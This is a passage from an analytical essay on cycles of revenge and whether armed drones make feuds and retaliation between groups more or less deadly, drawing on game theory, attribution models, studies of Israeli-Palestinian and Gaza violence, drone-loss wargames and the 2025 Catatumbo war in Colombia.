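Feuds are less widespread than the desire for revenge, which seems to be nearly universal. In *Homicide* (1988), the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found blood feuds, capital punishment or at least a stated wish for blood revenge in accounts of 57 of 60 societies. In a 1965 study of 50 societies, Keith and Charlotte Otterbein found that feuding was more common where related men lived close together and could quickly form a party to avenge a relative. If feuds depend on having brothers and cousins nearby, a drone might allow a small family, or a single survivor, to carry on a feud that would otherwise end.

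### Mistakes and forgiveness

Game theorists study retaliation with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to keep the peace or attack. With the payoffs from Phillips and colleagues' model of shared weapons, each player earns three points a round if both keep the peace and one point if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker earns five points and the victim earns none. A player using the tit-for-tat strategy begins peacefully and then copies the opponent's last move.

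Two tit-for-tat players keep the peace as long as neither makes a mistake. Suppose group A attacks by mistake in round 10. Group B attacks in round 11, but A doesn't, because it copies B's peaceful move from round 10. In round 12, A attacks and B doesn't. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes this alternation, which continues until somebody makes another mistake. Real groups often respond in turn instead of moving at the same time. The result is then worse, because B retaliates for A's mistake, A retaliates for B's attack, and every later move is an attack. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) notes that only another mistake can restore the peace.

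Even rare mistakes eventually ruin the peace. Let e be the chance that a player does the opposite of what it intended, and p the chance that it is peaceful in a given round. When both players move at the same time,

next p = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

When more than half of moves are peaceful, mistakes turn more peaceful moves into attacks than attacks into peaceful moves, so the peaceful share falls toward one-half. With mistakes in 1 percent of moves, it is about 68 percent after 50 rounds and 57 percent after 100. A lower error rate slows the decline, but in the long run each player still attacks half the time and earns an average of 2.25 points a round instead of three.

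Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that some unconditional generosity solves this problem without inviting exploitation. Suppose each player lets an attack pass with probability g. The long-run share of moves that are attacks is then

e / [1 − (1 − 2e)(1 − g)]

If 1 percent of moves are mistakes, forgiving one attack in ten reduces the share of moves that are attacks from 50 percent to about 8.5 percent. Forgiving one in three reduces it to about 3 percent.

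If victims forgive too often, attackers gain more than they lose. A player who attacks once without provocation gains two points, then loses three if it returns to peace while the victim retaliates. If the victim forgives a third of attacks, the expected loss is also two points, so with any more forgiveness the attacker would come out ahead on average. A player could instead retaliate only after two attacks in a row, but then an opponent could attack every other round without punishment.

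People seem to learn some of this. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play the game with random errors. When the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, the successful strategies did not retaliate against a first attack. But the players could lose only a little money, and it is much harder not to retaliate after a death.

In a real conflict, a mistake might be a pilot hitting the wrong truck, a fighter acting without orders, or software choosing the wrong target. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it didn't intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act crosses a line the state didn't know about. They warn that fighting at machine speed and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much could make unintended escalation more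 likely. They were writing about nuclear-armed states, and a militia that takes days to respond has more time to find out what happened. But an accident with an autonomous weapon could still start a feud, because the victim's relatives may not believe it was an accident.

### Blaming the wrong group

When there are three or more groups, a victim can also retaliate against the wrong one. If gang A attacks gang B and B blames gang C, then C has suffered an unprovoked attack and has its own reason to strike back. Suppose that every victim retaliates once, that it blames an innocent group with probability m, and that a guilty group accepts its punishment. The expected number of retaliatory attacks after one initial attack is

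1 / (1 − m)

If groups accept retaliation when they are guilty and strike back when they are not, one attack leads to an average of 1 retaliatory strike when victims always identify the attacker correctly. The average rises to 1.25 if victims are wrong a fifth of the time, and to 2 if they are wrong half the time. The real number could be much higher, because it is optimistic to assume that guilty groups accept their punishment. The group that made the first attack may also escape punishment while others fight.

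*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and can't reliably tell which one was responsible for an attack. In the model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become more aggressive too.

The model grew out of concern about cyberattacks. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, advise the United States to retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and to hold back when it isn't. Holding back works like the forgiveness in the repeated game, except that the victim forgives when it is unsure who attacked instead of at random. This policy would prevent many mistaken reprisals but also reward attackers who hide their identity well.

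A third party can exploit these mistakes by provoking a war between two others. In a letter that American forces obtained in early 2004, the jihadist leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi proposed attacking Iraq's Shiites so that they would strike back at Sunnis, who would then turn to his side for protection. In February 2006, bombers whom officials linked to his group destroyed the dome of a Shiite shrine in Samarra. The explosion killed nobody, but hundreds of people died in sectarian violence over the following days. The bombing accelerated a conflict in which killings between Sunnis and Shiites had already been increasing for more than a year.

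Zarqawi didn't need to hide who he was, because militias took revenge on Sunnis in general, much as an avenger in Montenegro could kill any man of the killer's clan. A provocateur can therefore succeed even when the victims correctly identify the attacker, as long as people hold a whole community responsible for what a few members do.

Small groups can also bring states into conflict. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and the two countries fought for four days in May. It is disputed who the gunmen were working for and whether they wanted a war. The attack required only guns. Drones would help a provocateur mainly when the best target is well guarded, or when wreckage from a widely used model could cast suspicion on someone else.

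### Do attacks provoke attacks?

The best-known statistical tests of retaliation concern Israelis and Palestinians. In *The Cycle of Violence*, Jaeger and Paserman (2008) analyzed daily deaths from September 2000 to January 2005, during the Second Intifada, an uprising that killed more than 3,200 Palestinians and about 1,000 Israelis. They found that past Israeli deaths helped predict Palestinian deaths, but past Palestinian deaths did not help predict Israeli deaths. They concluded that Israel reacted to violence in a predictable way and Palestinians did not.

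*Both sides retaliate in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* (Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher, 2010) counted rockets as well as deaths and reached a different conclusion. Palestinian rocket fire increased sharply after Israelis killed Palestinians. Palestinians also became more likely to kill at least one Israeli, although the number they killed did not rise. Most rockets kill nobody, so researchers who count only deaths miss most of this retaliation. The same problem could affect studies of small drones, which often crash or miss.

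Even the death counts may show Palestinian retaliation. *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada*, by Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock, reanalyzed Jaeger and Paserman's data. Predicting deaths from the previous eight days instead of the previous 14 lowered the p-value for a Palestinian response from 0.23 to 0.072. A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05, so this change alone is weak evidence. A measure of the total response gave a clearer result, even with the original 14 days. Palestinians eventually killed about 0.09 Israelis for each Palestinian death, while Israel killed about 1.3 Palestinians for each Israeli death. Asali and colleagues point out that Palestinian retaliation was slower and often failed because Palestinians faced severe restrictions on movement and had no unified command,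 and because Israeli forces thwarted many of their attacks.

These tests measure only the net effect of violence. In an early draft, Jaeger and Paserman (2005) say that an attack can provoke the other side to take revenge, deter it from doing so, or destroy its means of doing so. If an attack makes some militants eager for revenge and kills others who would have attacked, the effects may cancel out in the data. Drones could change the balance by making it easier for a group to take revenge after losing most of its fighters.

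*Mostly Deterred* (Abrahams, Berman and colleagues, 2019) studied weapons more like drones. It used UN security reports from 2007 to 2014 to count 16,475 rockets and mortar rounds that Gazan militants fired toward Israel and 8,653 Israeli airstrikes. It grouped these into 312 episodes separated by at least two days of quiet. In 61 percent of the episodes, only one side attacked, almost always the militants. Militants started 91 percent of the episodes and made the last attack in 85 percent. If each episode had caused the next, we would expect Israel to have started most of them, since it was usually hit last.

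However, when Israel did retaliate for an initial attack, the militants struck back 81 percent of the time. These exchanges usually lasted less than a week, so retaliation did not clearly set off an endless cycle. The calm that followed lasted roughly three to four days, whether or not Israel had retaliated. Israel was more likely to retaliate against large barrages and longer-range rockets, so the 81 percent may partly reflect how serious those episodes already were.

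Abrahams and colleagues think that earlier researchers' method led them to exaggerate the cycles. They created 100 artificial datasets in which each side reacted only to an attack from the day before. In 46 percent of them, the standard method also wrongly detected militants responding to airstrikes from two days before. Their own method can miss cycles, because a militant who waits three quiet days before taking revenge appears to start a new episode. They chose the two-day limit because most reprisals came within 48 hours, but they based this on only 26 Palestinian launches with a recorded motive. When they required 14 days of quiet between episodes, only 11 episodes remained, half of them lasted more than 55 days, and the share that were one-sided fell to 36 percent.

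Evidence from other conflicts also suggests that armed groups react to words as well as military force. *Verbal attacks on terrorist groups increase violence against civilians* reports that the Islamic State attacked civilians more after governments condemned or threatened it. These attacks peaked after two days and continued for about two weeks. The group also attacked civilians after military action, but it responded more strongly to words. A group this concerned with its reputation may retaliate even against a drone strike that kills nobody.

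### Losing a machine

When gunmen die in a raid, their friends and relatives also have deaths to avenge, even if their own side attacked first. A failed drone attack doesn't create this grievance. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg tested how people with military experience react to the loss of a drone. He split 28 of them into seven teams playing American planners and gave each team 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that it was a drone, and three that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

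None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams had favored strikes anyway, there was a one in 35 chance that they would be the three that lost a crew. The players joked about the lost drone, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In a separate survey of 158 officers, respondents chose harsher responses to the loss of a crewed plane than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot was rescued.

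Governments have sometimes behaved the same way. Russia did not visibly retaliate when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But the jet was also much more valuable than the drone, and shooting it down was the second incident in a short time.

These results apply to the side that loses the drone. They don't cover the people a drone attacks, who may have lost relatives, and the aircraft in the wargames was unarmed. The players were also Americans, whose military has a large fleet, whereas a militia with only three drones might care much more about losing one. Lin-Greenberg adds that an enemy who expects no retaliation may shoot down more drones, as he found in another wargame.

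In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg expects drones to make conflict between states more frequent but less intense. More frequent conflict seems at least as likely when small groups use drones, because a group that loses no fighters can attack again the next day. Whether the conflict is also less intense depends on how the victims respond.

### Do fewer deaths per strike calm a conflict?

Suppose each attack provokes an average of k retaliatory attacks, and each of those provokes k more. If k is below 1, the total number of attacks, including the initial one, is

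1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If k is 1 or more, the retaliation doesn't die out by itself. The table gives three invented examples.

| | Deaths per attack | k | Total attacks | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raids by gunmen | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Drones, if fewer deaths reduce the desire for revenge | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Drones, if safety makes revenge easier | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | 8 |

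In the last row, each drone attack kills a fifth as many people as a raid, but there are five times as many attacks, so total deaths are the same. Drones therefore calm a conflict only if they reduce people's desire for revenge more than they increase people's ability to take it.

The rockets from Gaza seem to have had both effects. Most killed nobody, and Israel often let several barrages pass before it responded, which kept most episodes short. But militants still fired on 1,283 of the 2,740 days that Abrahams and colleagues studied, and three episodes grew into major Israeli military operations. The blockade of Gaza and competition among militant groups gave the militants reasons to keep firing that had little to do with Israel's most recent airstrike.

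Cheap, safe attacks can also reduce the pressure to make peace. Wiessner put economic exhaustion first among the reasons the Enga stopped fighting, and two groups that lose only inexpensive machines may take much longer to reach that point. Mediators may see little urgency in a conflict that kills one person a week.

A war in Colombia shows how hard it is to test whether cheap strikes set off cycles of retaliation between two small groups that both use drones. The ELN, the country's largest rebel group, and the 33rd Front, a faction of former FARC rebels, had mostly tolerated each other in Catatumbo, a coca-growing region near the Venezuelan border. In January 2025, the ELN launched an offensive against the 33rd Front and people accused of supporting it, and more than 50,000 people fled within weeks. The attackers were mainly gunmen, so drones did not start the war. Both groups later used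 explosive drones, and fighting was still driving people from their homes at the end of the year.

Some attacks became less deadly, but that clearly didn't end the war. It's much harder to tell whether drones prolonged it, since both groups also wanted the region's coca and smuggling routes and kept fighting on the ground. To find out, researchers would have to identify which attacks were retaliation for which, then compare how often the groups retaliated after drone strikes with how often they did after shootings that killed similar numbers of people.
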